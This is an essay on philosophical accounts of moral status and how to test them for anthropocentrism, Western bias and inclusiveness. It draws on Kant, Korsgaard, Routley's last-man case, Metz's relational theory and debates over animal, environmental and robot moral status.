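# Anthropocentrism, Western bias and inclusiveness as tests for accounts of moral status

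## What an account of moral status must do, and how one is judged

A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that others can wrong it. "Moral standing" and "moral considerability" usually mean the same thing. Nearly everyone grants moral status to adult humans, and most people grant some to dogs and pigs. Philosophers disagree about human embryos, insects, trees, rivers, whole species and, more recently, robots. An account of moral status is a theory about which of these beings matter, why, and how much. Critics often complain that such theories put humans at the centre (anthropocentrism), treat European and North American assumptions as universal (Western bias), or leave out beings that ought to count (a failure of inclusiveness). Using these complaints as tests requires first being clear about what the theories are supposed to do.

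### Wronging the owner and wronging the pig

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren explained the idea in *Moral status* (1997) with an example that Nowak quotes in *Death as the Cessation of an Organism and the Moral Status Alternative* (2023). You go on holiday and leave a friend in charge of your house. If the friend sells your kitchen appliances and disappears, this wrongs you, and nobody supposes that it wrongs the refrigerator. If the friend sells your pet pig to a meat packing plant, it is "less clear", Warren wrote, that you are the only victim. If the friend sells your baby to a black-market broker, almost nobody would doubt that the child is wronged too. Many readers will feel sure about the pig as well, but Warren's caution is fair at this stage, because settling the matter requires a view about what gives a creature a claim of its own. The baby has something that the refrigerator lacks,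 which philosophers call the ground of moral status, and most of their disagreement is about what it is.

Your friend did have a duty concerning the refrigerator, but it was a duty to you. Philosophers call this an indirect duty, as opposed to a direct duty, which we have to the being itself. Kant held that all our duties concerning animals are indirect. In a passage quoted in Gruen and Monsó's *The Moral Status of Animals* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy), he considers a man who shoots a dog that is too old to work. Kant thought that the man fails in no duty to the dog, since the dog cannot judge, but that he damages his own humanity, and that people who are cruel to animals become hard towards other people. On Kant's view, one could therefore treat dogs very well while denying them any moral status. Gruen and Monsó find this unsatisfying because, they argue, someone who sets a cat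 on fire wrongs the cat, whatever else he does to his character.

Kind treatment, then, is poor evidence of moral status. So is the gravity of a wrong, as Jaworska and Tannenbaum warn in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Grounds of Moral Status*. It may be worse for a parent to kill their own child than to kill a stranger's, but the two children have the same status. Being the parent gives them an extra reason not to kill their own child. On Jaworska and Tannenbaum's analysis, reasons that come from moral status are impartial, meaning that they bind every moral agent, including an intelligent Martian who has never met the child. This requirement counts from the start against any theory that bases status on particular relationships, and a defender of such a theory may well dispute it.

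A moral agent is a being that can recognise moral claims and act on them. A moral patient is a being that has moral status, whether or not it can act morally. Babies are patients but not yet agents. They cannot voice their claims, so adults do it for them, but the claims still belong to the babies. Janssens (2021) argues in *Animal Business*, a paper on what companies owe to animals, that the same is true of sentient animals. Some theories tie the two roles together. Contractualists, who derive morality from a hypothetical agreement among rational agents, can easily explain why anyone able to make and keep the agreement has moral status, but find it harder to explain why babies do.

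Even the definition of moral status can prejudge who has it. A well-known definition from the philosopher David DeGrazia requires that a being have interests and that moral agents have obligations regarding it that rest at least partly on those interests. This excludes mountains from the start, unless "interest" is understood very broadly. Jaworska and Tannenbaum's definition requires only that there be moral reasons, for the being's own sake, to treat it in certain ways. Theirs is the better starting point for a dispute about who counts, because any exclusion then needs an argument.

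A few philosophers would rather drop the term "moral status". In *Rethinking our Assumptions about Moral Status* (this report's second-hand source for DeGrazia's definition), Clarke and Savulescu (2021) report complaints that the term obscures or distorts our view of how to treat particular individuals. In its favour, they mention that it connects what we owe a being with what the being is like better than the vocabulary of interests and obligations does. An account of moral status has to supply that connection.

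### More status and less

Whether a being has moral status is a separate question from how much it has. Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe "full moral status", the top of the usual scale, as a set of protections. The core is a very strong presumption against killing a being, experimenting on it or otherwise interfering with it, which holds even when interference would save several others. Some philosophers add a strong reason to help the being and to treat it fairly. A lesser status might consist of weaker versions of these reasons, or of fewer reasons, such as a presumption against hurting a chicken but none against killing it. Even the lowest status means that harming the being requires some justification, whereas clipping a fingernail, which has no moral status, requires none.

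Unequal treatment does not prove unequal moral status. The utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer gives equal weight to the equal interests of humans and animals, but he also thinks that death is very bad for an ordinary adult human and not very bad for most animals. He can therefore save a human before a rabbit without giving the human higher status. "Full" moral status is also not necessarily the highest possible status. Clarke and Savulescu point out that if superior cognitive capacities give humans higher status than other animals, then beings with capacities superior to ours might have higher status than we do.

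### The accounts that recur

The oldest account still under discussion grounds moral status in rational agency. Kant based moral status on autonomy, the capacity to set ends by practical reasoning, and accepted that we may treat beings without it as mere means. Later writers in this tradition have proposed self-awareness, the capacity to value things or the capacity to care.

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, thought this was the wrong criterion and asked instead whether animals can suffer. Accounts that follow him, including Singer's, base moral status on sentience, the capacity for experiences that feel good or bad. Tom Regan, who defended animal rights on non-utilitarian grounds, required somewhat more. His "subject-of-a-life" has beliefs, desires, memory and a sense of the future.

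Other philosophers think a being can have moral status without a mind. Paul Taylor requires only that an organism have a good of its own, which we can promote or damage, and a tree meets that condition as well as a dog does. Accounts that rest on features of the individual being, such as rational agency, sentience or life, are property-based. Holists attribute moral status to larger wholes. On the view associated with Aldo Leopold and J. Baird Callicott, an ecosystem can have moral status, perhaps because of its harmony and beauty.

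Two further families of accounts make relations central. Mark Coeckelbergh and David Gunkel, who write mainly about robots, hold a social-relational account, on which status arises in actual relations and encounters and we cannot infer it from a being's inner properties. Thaddeus Metz, who draws on African ethics, holds that status depends on a capacity for relationship, which a being may have without ever using it. A hermit nobody has met would have this capacity but no actual relations. Metz calls this kind of view "modal-relational". His rough statement of it, in the chapter *Defending a Relational Account of Moral Status* (2024), is that a being has greater moral status the more capable it is of communing with us, or the more capable we are of communing with it.

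Warren argued that no single property can account for moral status. She proposed seven principles, under which life, sentience, moral agency, ecological importance and social ties can each give rise to obligations of some kind. She even allowed that beings who already have moral status can confer it on others, and gave the example of Uluru, the Australian rock formation that Aboriginal people hold sacred.

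### How philosophers judge an account

An account of moral status must at least be consistent, which can be harder than it sounds. Suppose someone holds that intelligence puts humans above other animals, that more intelligence means more status, and that all ordinary adults are equals. They must give up at least one of these claims, since adults differ in intelligence. The usual solution is to set a threshold above which everyone has the same status. But then the theorist must explain why the threshold is where it is and why differences above it don't matter. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* raises the same objection to sentience. It argues that most of the properties philosophers cite come in degrees, so a theory has to justify both the property and how much of it is enough.

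Philosophers also check theories against considered judgements, the verdicts about cases that people still hold after reflection. In *An African Theory of Moral Status*, Metz (2011) starts from widespread judgements that humans and animals have the same kind of status in different degrees, that a severely mentally incapacitated human has a greater status than an animal with identical internal properties, and that a newborn has a greater status than a mid-to-late-stage foetus. He claims that his own account explains these judgements well and that holism and property-based accounts do not. He has since defended his wider ethical theory by its fit with a broad range of moral intuitions.

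This kind of evidence is never decisive, because one can always give up the judgement and keep the theory. Jaworska and Tannenbaum describe a "commonsense view" on which infants and people with severe cognitive impairments have full moral status while most animals do not, and they conclude from their survey that no existing account fully captures it. Regan and Singer conclude instead that common sense is wrong about the animals. John Rawls called the process of revising principles in the light of cases, and cases in the light of principles, "reflective equilibrium", and it does not determine in advance which of the two should be revised.

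A theory should also explain its verdicts, since even an accurate list of who counts doesn't tell us why they count. Some Kantians argue roughly that whenever you rationally choose anything as worth having, you presuppose the value of your own capacity to choose, and by extension the value of that capacity in anyone. Utilitarians say that morality is about protecting and promoting interests, and that a being which feels nothing has none. Both arguments are open to attack, but they do offer explanations. Jaworska and Tannenbaum observe that the literature doesn't explain why most of the other proposed grounds would confer moral status. They particularly criticize environmentalists who credit plants with interests without explaining why interests of that sort should give rise to moral status. Warren's theory raises a related worry. Its seven principles can match more of our judgements than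 a single principle could, but the more principles a theory has, the less it explains by any of them.

Finally, people have to act on these theories. If all living things have equal status, a gardener pulling up weeds needs some principle for settling the conflict. Taylor supplied such principles, but according to Jaworska and Tannenbaum, the principles also need a justification, which cannot be that the gardener has higher status. They add that accounts appealing to the harmony or beauty of an ecosystem give no guidance about such conflicts.

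### Where the three concerns enter

Some of the concerns belong on this list as requirements on a theory's verdicts. Clarke and Savulescu say that to match ordinary intuitions, a theory would need to give infants full status, give at least some animals partial status, and be "species neutral" rather than anthropocentric. They think few people would deny that cognitively sophisticated non-humans could exist and that full moral status would be appropriate for them. Inclusiveness is also mostly a matter of verdicts, and a theory can include too many beings or too few. Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, objects that Matthew Liao's theory, which rests rights on the physical basis for moral agency, does "too much and too little" because it gives rights to some who may not deserve them and provides no grounds for giving them to others who arguably do.

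Western bias more often comes up as a suspicion about how philosophers reached their verdicts. Metz rejects the idea of drawing moral conclusions from metaphysical premises. *How not to ground an African moral theory* replies that Metz himself derives the moral status of persons from value-conferring properties, which is also metaphysics, and suggests that African ontologies should get the same openness as Western ones. One could accept every verdict Metz reaches about babies and animals and still make this complaint. Anthropocentrism can raise a similar suspicion, because the commonsense view used as evidence against so many theories is an opinion that humans hold about humans. It is also fair to ask which people share a judgement that a philosopher calls "widespread".

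The three concerns have separate histories, and no author seems to have combined them into one test. Richard Ryder coined "speciesism" in the 1970s, while campaigning in Oxford, to name a prejudice in favour of humans that he thought similar to racism, and Singer popularised the word. Environmental philosophers extended the criticism of human-centredness to theories that grant moral status to animals but no further. The charge of Western bias comes largely from African philosophy, where Metz contrasted his account with the holist and individualist theories that dominate the English-language literature. Worries about exclusion are much older, since foreigners, women and racial minorities have long been denied moral status. In recent philosophy, the worry has continued in work on cognitive disability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Disability and Moral Status* traces the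 claim that some humans lack full status mainly to accounts that base that status on individual attributes. Robot ethics then raised the question of exclusion for machines.

Showing that an account is biased does not show that it is false. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, apologists for slavery appealed to quasi-scientific theories of racial difference. Their interest in the conclusion was a good reason to distrust them, but the theories are discredited because there was no evidence for them. An account can also be unbiased and still be false. A theory that gave moral status to everything heavier than ten kilograms would be absurd, even though it would favour no species or culture.

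How much a proof of bias weakens a theory depends on what the evidence for the theory was. If it was mainly the theory's fit with our judgements about cases, and those judgements are biased, the theory has lost much of its evidence, though it might still be true. If the theory was supported by an independent argument, such as the Kantian one about the value of choosing, the prejudices of the person who first gave the argument do not refute it, and the critic still has to find a faulty premise.

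## How an account is tested for anthropocentrism

In European AI policy, "human-centric" is praise, while in environmental ethics, "human-centred" is usually a criticism. *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (Battaglia 2026) compares the two fields and argues that each relies on its own abstract idea of the human. The word "anthropocentric" also covers several different views, and a theory of moral status can be anthropocentric in one sense but not in the others. Critics therefore have to say which sense they mean before they test for it.

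### What the charge can mean

Ethical anthropocentrism is the view that only humans have moral status, or that humans have far more of it than anything else. Battaglia calls the strict version normative anthropocentrism: only human interests matter morally, and the interests of other beings matter only when they affect humans. Routley and Routley (1979), in *Against the Inevitability of Human Chauvinism*, called the milder version the "Greater Value Thesis" and rejected that too. Suppose your boat has room for one more passenger, and you must choose between Adolf Hitler and a wombat that has lived a decent and kindly life. The thesis obliges you to save Hitler, and the Routleys would have saved the wombat. (A defender could reply that Hitler forfeited his claim, but then something besides species affects the ranking.)

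Axiological anthropocentrism holds that all value, even that of forests, dogs and gods, comes from human purposes or human valuing. Sætra (2021), in *Challenging the Neo-Anthropocentric Relational Approach to Robot Rights*, takes the ethical and axiological types from environmental ethics and warns that people often confuse them. A person can hold either view without the other. An axiological anthropocentrist can grant moral status to every river if humans find value in doing so, which no strict ethical anthropocentrist would do. Someone else might think that a canyon would be valuable for its beauty even if nobody had ever lived, but that we can wrong only humans. That person is an ethical anthropocentrist but not an axiological one.

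Perspectival anthropocentrism is the fact that humans make the judgments, using human brains and languages. Sætra doesn't list it as a separate type, though he mentions philosophers who think it makes anthropocentrism unavoidable. Every theory humans have proposed is anthropocentric in this sense, including the deep ecology of Arne Næss, who gave midges and ticks the same right to flourish as humans. Anthropocentrism of this kind therefore can't count against one theory in particular.

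People also call it anthropocentric to measure other beings by human traits, even when doing so favours animals. When the Nonhuman Rights Project, an American legal group, asked New York courts to recognise chimpanzees as legal persons, it submitted affidavits from primatologists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, these described how closely chimpanzees resemble humans in communication, happiness and their sense of the future. Stressing this resemblance may be good strategy in a human court, but it does little for animals whose minds are complex in other ways.

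Believing that only humans can be moral agents is not anthropocentric in any of these senses. Battaglia draws on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who tie moral responsibility to control over one's actions. If only humans have that control, only humans have duties. These duties are a burden and don't entitle humans to anything.

### Swap the species

The simplest test is to change a being's species, hold everything else about it fixed, and see whether the theory gives it a different moral status. If a theory ranks you above a creature that thinks, suffers and loves as you do but hatched from an egg on another planet, species makes the difference. This is speciesism in Ryder and Singer's sense. They object that species membership is a matter of luck, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article on animals calls it no more morally interesting than being born in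 Malaysia or Canada.

The Routleys used a swap of this kind against philosophers who tried to settle the matter by definition. Some had defined "value" in terms of benefits to people, or had claimed that talk of non-human rights makes no sense. The Routleys replied that a club cannot justify its membership policy by pointing to its own rules, since white men could have set up a "Moral Club" for themselves in the same way. They added that science fiction writers sensibly discuss how humans and intelligent aliens should treat each other. Even if all humans and nothing else had some morally important trait, the trait itself would be what mattered morally, and it would be an accident that only humans had it.

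Swapping a being's species is a fair test only if nothing else changes. Turning a baby into a piglet also changes its parents, its prospects and what it will ever be able to understand, so a different verdict on the piglet is little evidence that the account relies on species. (Comparing humans and animals with similar capacities is a test of inclusiveness.) The swap also fails to detect proxies for species. A theory that gave moral status only to beings able to learn English would pass because it never mentions species, yet on Earth it would exclude nearly all nonhumans.

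### Remove the humans

In 1973 Richard Routley asked his audience to imagine the last man alive after the collapse of the world system, who kills every animal and plant he can reach, perhaps painlessly. Lamb (2018) explains in *The Last Man* that Routley was attacking a principle he thought basic to Western ethics, that people may do as they wish as long as they don't harm others or irreparably harm themselves. The last man has nobody left to harm, and we can suppose he doesn't harm himself, so the principle implies that he does nothing wrong. Routley thought he obviously does wrong, and concluded that the principle is false. In a second version, which is closer to ordinary economic life, the last generation of humans exterminates wild animals and fish, farms all the arable land and replaces the remaining forests with quarries and plantations.

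We can use the story to test a theory by removing every human interest, present and future, and checking whether anything still matters under that theory. Lamb notes that the destruction could even happen after the man's own death, so that he gets nothing out of it. If forests matter only for timber, scenery or the pleasure of knowing that they are there, the theory gives no reason to object to the destruction.

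Lamb cautions that the example refutes only one principle and leaves its replacement almost entirely open. Routley denied that an environmental ethic must give rights to trees, and his original paper does not explicitly claim that living things have intrinsic value. He also considered a repair on which an act is wrong if it *would* harm people, were there any in the environment to be harmed. An anthropocentrist could accept this and condemn the last man by appealing to harm to hypothetical humans. Routley thought the repair "none too adequate".

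Value also differs from moral status. Lamb quotes the philosopher H. J. McCloskey, who observed that a duty to preserve a great painting, even if it falls to the last person in the universe, is not a duty *to* the painting. The last man might likewise act wrongly in felling a tree without wronging the tree. His story therefore exposes axiological anthropocentrism but is less useful against the ethical kind. Testing a theory of moral status requires asking whether he wrongs anyone or anything, and changing what he harms. If he shoots a healthy dog, he can wrong it on an account based on sentience, because the dog loses the rest of a good life. If he burns a forest with no sentient creatures, he can wrong something only on holist accounts or on accounts such as Taylor's, which give moral status to living things without minds.

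Our reactions to such cases are not very stable evidence. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore compared the most beautiful world imaginable with a world that was a heap of filth, neither of which any human could ever see, and thought it better that the beautiful one should exist. By 1912 he believed that nothing could be good in itself unless it contained some feeling and some other form of consciousness. The last man case has a complication that Moore's worlds avoid, because we may be reacting partly to the man's vandalism. One way to check is to imagine that a meteorite burns the forest instead. If the loss still seems bad, we were not reacting only to his character.

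### Find out why the ground was chosen

The Routleys also addressed traits that serve as proxies for being human and that a species swap fails to detect. They set three conditions a trait must meet to justify reserving moral consideration for humans. At least all properly functioning humans, including infants, must have the trait, and no non-human may have it. The trait must also explain, without circularity, why things that lack it may be used as mere instruments.

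The Routleys applied the conditions to some thirty candidate traits, including using tools, feeling shame, laughing at oneself, knowing that one will die and being capable of religious faith. Each trait failed at least one condition. Reason also failed, because many humans lack it if it means doing logic and proving theorems, and many animals have it if it means solving practical problems. They also asked why reasoning, in either sense, should admit anyone to the Moral Club when mixing concrete does not, given that concrete is far more conspicuous in modern society than reason.

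The first two conditions apply only to someone defending a humans-only view, but the demand for an explanation applies to every account. If the theorist can explain why the ground matters without mentioning that humans have it, its popularity among humans is no objection. The suspicion of bias is fair if the theorist can't give such a reason, or raises the standard whenever an animal meets it.

Even when a ground for moral status is reasonable, researchers can go wrong in looking for it. Ye's essay on consciousness research, *Anthropocentrism* (2025), calls it "pernicious" to turn human-specific traits into universal requirements and then dismiss evidence that doesn't fit. Her best example is the mirror test. Children usually recognise themselves in a mirror at about two, and great apes, elephants, dolphins and some corvids also pass. Dogs fail, but they rely mainly on smell. When the researcher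 Alexandra Horowitz built an "olfactory mirror" in 2017, dogs distinguished their own altered scent from others. Ye thinks this suggests a form of self-recognition suited to the animal. The evidence is only suggestive, but it does show that failing a visual test is poor evidence that a dog has no sense of self.

Ye thinks that scientists made the same mistake about fish. For decades they dismissed fish pain on the ground that pain needs something like a human neocortex, although fish detect harmful stimuli with specialised receptors and learn to avoid them. *Non-anthropocentrism as Participation alongside Perspective* (Wehrheim 2024) discusses Frans de Waal's work on wasps, which can recognise faces, but by different physiological means from ours. The absence of a human mechanism therefore does not prove that an animal lacks the ability. Judging by human traits can also lead people to attribute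 too much, as when, in Ye's example, they attribute consciousness to a language model merely because it converses fluently.

These cases concern how we detect a ground of moral status, such as sentience, and leave open whether choosing that ground is itself anthropocentric.

### Ask whose recognition it takes

Wehrheim, following the Indigenous philosopher Brian Burkhart, observes that humans tacitly take a central role as soon as they assume that they are in a position to ascribe moral considerability to others. This is true, but ascribing can mean two very different things. In many theories, humans recognize a status that a being already has, just as a man is innocent or guilty before a court rules. A being nobody has noticed therefore has the same status as one everybody has noticed. In other theories, human recognition gives the being its status, as a government makes someone a citizen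 by granting citizenship.

A simple version of contractualism belongs with the citizenship cases. The Routleys considered whether human agents might contract on behalf of rivers and forests. They objected that a river would then need a human sponsor who was free to refuse, so the river could not oblige anyone. People who declined to join the contract could also be used as mere instruments, "whatever their capacity for suffering". Sætra makes a related complaint about accounts that derive a robot's moral standing from how humans relate to it.

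A theory that makes moral status depend on recognition is anthropocentric if the recognition must come from humans. If recognition by any moral agent would do, including Martians, the theory favours moral agents over moral patients, which may be objectionable for other reasons but is not a preference for humans.

### Kant and Korsgaard under the four tests

Kant's account gives moral status only to rational agents and classes everything else as things. He also held that being able to think "I" raises humans infinitely above everything else on earth. His account gets mixed results when tested for anthropocentrism, even though these claims make it look easy to criticize.

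The Kantian theory passes the species swap, because a rational Martian would count as much as a rational human. It has difficulty with humans who cannot reason, such as infants and people in comas. A Kantian who gives them full status simply because they are human fails the swap. Allen Wood's solution is to include beings that potentially have a rational nature, once had it, or have part of it or its necessary conditions. Wood's formula does not mention species either, but anyone who adopts it must also apply it to animals, some of which may have part of a rational nature.

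On Kant's view, an Earth without humans would contain only things. His indirect duties would only partly apply to the last man, who could still damage his own humanity by mistreating animals but would have no people left to become hard towards. Battaglia also reports an objection by the environmental philosopher Katie McShane that mistreating animals may have no effect on a person's attitudes. In any case, these duties are not owed to the animals themselves. Strictly, the theory is centred on reason, since other rational beings would still matter, but on Earth this is hard to distinguish from being centred on humans.

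Kant does better when one asks why he chose this ground. His followers' argument from the value of choosing does not depend on flattering humans. Also, of the traits on the Routleys' long list, being morally responsible for one's actions is the only one they faulted solely for leaving some humans out. But his followers' argument shows at most that rational beings are ends, not that everything else is merely a means. In a passage that Christine Korsgaard discusses in her lecture *Fellow Creatures*, Kant imagines the first man who told a sheep that nature had given it a pelt for his use. The man took the pelt and from then on regarded animals as means and no longer as fellow creatures. Kant describes the man as becoming aware of a prerogative, but a critic will say that the man claimed it without justification.

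Korsgaard replies by keeping Kant's method and changing his conclusion. She argues that when you pursue something, you treat your own good as worth pursuing and demand that others respect it. Much of that good, such as avoiding pain, matters to you because you are an animal, not because you are rational. So you already treat the good of an animal as valuable, and it would be arbitrary to deny that the same sort of good matters in other animals. We therefore owe duties to the animals themselves. Korsgaard still believes that only humans can step back from a desire and ask whether it gives them a reason to act, but she thinks this explains why we have duties, not that it limits claims to us. Korsgaard (2022), in *Précis of fellow creatures*, describes the book in which she develops this view as a Kantian account of the grounds of our obligations to other animals. Birch (2019), in *The place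 of animals in Kantian ethics*, calls it a bold attempt at something with which Kantian ethics has "struggled terribly".

On this revised account, the last man wrongs the animals he kills. A lifeless river still has no claim on him, since Korsgaard thinks anything good must be good for some living creature.

Recognition is a harder question for Korsgaard. She says that in demanding recognition from one another, we demand that our natural concerns "be accorded the status of values". If concerns become values only when a rational agent makes this demand, the hens' pain would have no value or disvalue in a world of hens and foxes with no rational agents. If the demand only acknowledges what was already good or bad for the hen, this problem disappears, but there is less reason to start from rational agency. Even on the first reading, any rational agent, human or not, could make the demand, so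 Korsgaard's theory is not anthropocentric here in the narrow sense.

### Is preferring humans a prejudice?

Some philosophers, most famously Bernard Williams, would accept that their account fails the species swap but deny that this matters. According to *The Human Prejudice*, the University of Oregon's notice of a lecture he gave there, Williams said that many people treat "humanity" as an ethical idea, so that whether a creature is human makes a basic moral difference. He argued that critics who compare this to racism are deeply mistaken and are themselves projecting human attitudes onto the universe. *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)*, a set of teaching notes, includes his example of a burning building. If you are told that a human being is trapped inside, you already have a reason to help, without first asking about the person's cognitive capacities.

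Williams is surely right that people think this way, and it would be odd to demand a list of someone's capacities before rescuing them. But the example doesn't show a difference in moral status. If being human matters in the way being family does, it may justify helping humans first without affecting anyone else's moral status. It would also give a passing Martian no reason to help, whereas a reason based on moral status should apply to the Martian too. If Williams thinks being human does affect moral status, he has to explain why it can when being white cannot. *A Sensible Speciesism?*, which defends Williams, lists this objection among Julian Savulescu's, along with the arbitrariness of species membership and Williams's reliance on a disputed theory of reasons.

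Shelly Kagan's doubts are narrower. He once found Singer's argument compelling but now thinks it fails to show that speciesism is a mere prejudice. The species swap shows that a theory treats species as relevant, but the critic needs a separate premise to show that species is irrelevant. Calling species membership luck isn't enough, because having a nervous system that can feel pain is also luck, and Singer thinks that matters a great deal. In *Why Speciesism is Wrong*, Singer replies that Kagan has misconstrued both his argument and the principle of equal consideration of interests. *Speciesism, Prejudice, and Epistemic Peer Disagreement* agrees with Kagan's conclusion but concedes that many philosophers have found his argument "deeply unsatisfactory", and offers a different argument.

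Kagan also suspects that most people who seem to be speciesists are really "modal personists", who give special consideration to persons, meaning roughly rational and self-aware beings, and to beings that could have been persons. This would explain why many of us rank a human with severe brain damage above a pig with similar abilities, since only the human could have been a person. The view would also give an intelligent alien full consideration, so it passes the species swap while preserving much of common sense. McMahan, in *On ‘Modal Personism’*, objects that the view covers fewer cases than it seems to. Kagan's category includes only non-persons that have lost the potential to become persons, and on one plausible theory of what we are, it includes considerably fewer. McMahan argues that if Kagan widened the category to include beings that still have this potential, the view would have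 implausible implications about abortion and certain animals. Kagan isn't confident that modal personism can be defended adequately.

### Does the human standpoint excuse the rest?

Environmental philosophers have also disagreed about whether human-centredness is a fault. When a colleague called John Passmore a "human chauvinist", Passmore replied, in a passage that Lamb quotes, that he treated human interests as paramount and did not apologise for it. He thought that traditional morality already condemned pollution and the destruction of ecosystems because they injure people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Environmental Ethics* calls such positions "enlightened anthropocentrism".

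Bryan Norton's "weak anthropocentrism" is the most developed of these positions. Norton distinguishes the preferences people happen to feel from those they would hold after reflection, and he thinks nature can move us from the first to the second. Someone who wants to drain a swamp, for example, may change their mind after paddling through it. Once we count considered preferences and the needs of future generations, Norton expects human-centred and nature-centred ethics to agree about policy. The dispute might then not matter to a legislator, but the two sides would still disagree about why the swamp deserves protection. The last man objection also still applies, because with no humans left there are no considered preferences. In *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of ‘Love’*, McShane (2008) replied to Norton that her objections to anthropocentrism apply to the weak form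 as much as to the strong. Battaglia similarly argues that anthropocentrism undermines attitudes such as love, respect and awe, which could support a better relationship with the non-human world.

The most sweeping defence of anthropocentrism is that a non-anthropocentric ethics is impossible because all our values are human values. The Routleys found no explicit statement of this argument, so they wrote one out. In their version, values depend on the preferences of valuers, which depend on the valuers' interests. Since the valuers are humans, values depend on human interests.

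Their reply is that the second premise is false, for the same reason that egoism is. Egoists wrongly infer that everyone acts selfishly from the fact that everyone acts on their own preferences, since people can prefer things that do them no good. Likewise, the fact that humans rank values does not mean that they rank them for human benefit. Someone may work for years to save a wilderness that they never expect to see. This person has an "interest" in the wilderness if the word covers everything that anyone values, but the conclusion is then only that human values depend on what humans value. Nobody disputes that, and it doesn't support the claim that only humans count.

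Ye also believes that the human standpoint is inescapable, and compares it to spectacles we can never take off. But she separates the claim that we have to use human concepts from the claim that those concepts sometimes mislead us, which the defence treats as one. We cannot avoid using human concepts, but we can often correct the mistakes they lead to. The researchers who changed their minds about fish were still thinking like humans when they replaced a test based on human anatomy with one based on what pain does, and checked whether fish met it. A scientist who kept the old test because the human standpoint is inescapable would have been wrong about fish, and the standpoint would not have excused the mistake.

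Our human standpoint is a reason for humility. Wehrheim points out that other species may have emotions or abilities so unlike ours that we would not think to look for them, and we cannot correct a mistake that nobody can notice. She recommends giving other beings the benefit of the doubt. But there is doubt about strawberries as well as squid, and the human standpoint does not settle how far to extend that benefit.

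## How an account is tested for Western bias

The "principles of robotics", a set of British guidelines from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, describe robots as only tools, though very special ones. Gunkel objected that this seems right from the standpoint of Western culture but may not from another. His example was Japan, where the city of Nanto entered Paro, a therapeutic robot seal, in the household register. Kureha (呉羽, 2021), in *日本人とロボット* ("The Japanese and Robots"), recounts the objection and doubts that Japanese attitudes to robots are as distinctive as people say.

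Someone who accuses the British guidelines of Western bias might mean that only Westerners wrote them, or that they assume a line between persons and tools that other people don't draw. The complaint might also be that Western academics approved them by their own standards, or that they would harm people who live by other views. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and one can be true of a theory even if the others are false.

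### Four complaints and the evidence for each

The simplest complaint is that a theory's sources are all Western. A reader can check this by going through the bibliography or, for a whole field, by counting where the authors work. A lopsided count is a reason to suspect that the field has missed some relevant arguments, but it doesn't show that any particular assumption is wrong, or even peculiar to the West. A philosopher who cites only European sources may be defending a claim that people elsewhere also accept, such as that pain is bad for whoever feels it. Counting where authors work can also hide Western influence, since a philosopher in Kyoto or Accra can write a Kantian book.

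The complaint about premises is more serious. Critics usually object to the idea of a self-contained individual, whose nature depends on nobody else, or to a sharp line between persons and things, or between nature and artefacts. They have to show that the theory needs the premise and that a serious tradition outside the West rejects it. This can be hard, because an assumption common in the West may be common elsewhere too. The belief that God put humans in charge of other creatures is a standard example of Western human-centredness. But Ikari, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Religion-related Values Differently Influence Moral Attitude for Robots*, point out that it appears in both Genesis and the Qur'an, neither of which comes from Europe.

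Western scholars may also be biased when they decide what counts as a good account. The requirement of impartiality, for example, counts against theories based on kinship, but that alone doesn't make it biased, since there may be good reasons for it. Better evidence of bias would be a standard applied unequally, as when a referee rejects river spirits because they can't be observed but accepts human dignity, which can't be observed either.

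Scholars also decide which questions deserve attention. The futurist Sohail Inayatullah, who co-wrote an essay on robot rights in 1988, recalled that Pakistani colleagues mocked him for it, saying that they themselves had "neither human rights, economic rights or rights to our own language and local culture". More recently, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk dismissed the debate about robot rights as "first world problems". In their literature review, *The Moral Consideration of Artificial Entities*, Harris and Anthis (2021) quote both complaints and reply that academic discussion of the topic is growing, so many scholars evidently find it worthwhile. That is true, but it does not answer the Pakistani colleagues' objection if most of those scholars live in rich countries.

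Finally, applying an account can harm people or override their way of life. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *Three challenges for a global AI ethics*, says that Inuit cultures see the animals they hunt for food as spiritual beings who need to be respected. If a distant government decided that seals have a right to life and banned the hunt, it would overrule people who already give seals a kind of moral standing, and it might deprive them of food and income. The evidence for this complaint is what happens to the people affected, including whether anyone consulted them. Such evidence would count against the ban, since every serious account gives moral status to the hunters too. It would not prove that seals have no right to life, because officials can do a great deal of harm when they apply a true theory.

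### Replace the premise and look again

Testing the premises involves listing everything the argument needs, marking the steps that another developed tradition rejects, and replacing them with that tradition's own view to see whether the verdicts change. A developed tradition is one whose members have argued about the view and answered objections to it, so a proverb or an opinion poll is not enough. It is best to change one premise at a time, because otherwise you cannot tell which one changed the verdicts.

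The division between persons and things is a good place to try this, since so much can depend on it. A Kantian argument against giving some being moral status might go like this:

1. Everything is either a person or a thing.
2. Persons have moral status, and things have none.
3. Only beings that can reason are persons.
4. This being cannot reason.

The being therefore has no moral status, whether it is a dog, a river or a robot.

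Premise 4 is a factual claim, but people have rejected each of the other premises. According to Coeckelbergh, the Māori see all life as interconnected, including rivers, mountains and forests, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand is a legal person because of this view. Companies are legal persons too, so legal personhood does not prove moral status. Suppose we replace premise 2 with the claim that whatever belongs to this network of life has moral status. Adult humans keep their moral status, so the charge of bias does not change the verdict on them, but the dog and the river gain a status that the Kantian denied them.

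The robot's status is less clear, because we have not decided whether something made in a factory can belong to a network of life. This depends on a further distinction, between nature and artefacts, which we can test only with the help of a tradition that rejects it. The old Japanese stories about *tsukumogami*, tools that acquire a soul after long use, may provide one. But Kureha notes that these tools sometimes curse people, and someone who fears such a tool need not think they owe it anything.

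Removing premise 2 without replacing it defeats the argument against the river's moral status, but it also defeats the same argument against a refrigerator's. Showing that the division between persons and things is a local custom therefore does not show that rivers or robots have moral status. To show that, a critic needs another account of what gives a being moral status, and others can test the premises of that account too.

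A changed verdict does not prove bias either, because there may be a good argument for the original premise. The Kantian argument from the value of choosing supports only the first half of premise 2, but the verdicts on the dog and the river depend on the second half. The test therefore reveals a real weakness, but it is harder to call that weakness Western, since two Western philosophers, Bentham and Korsgaard, rejected the second half.

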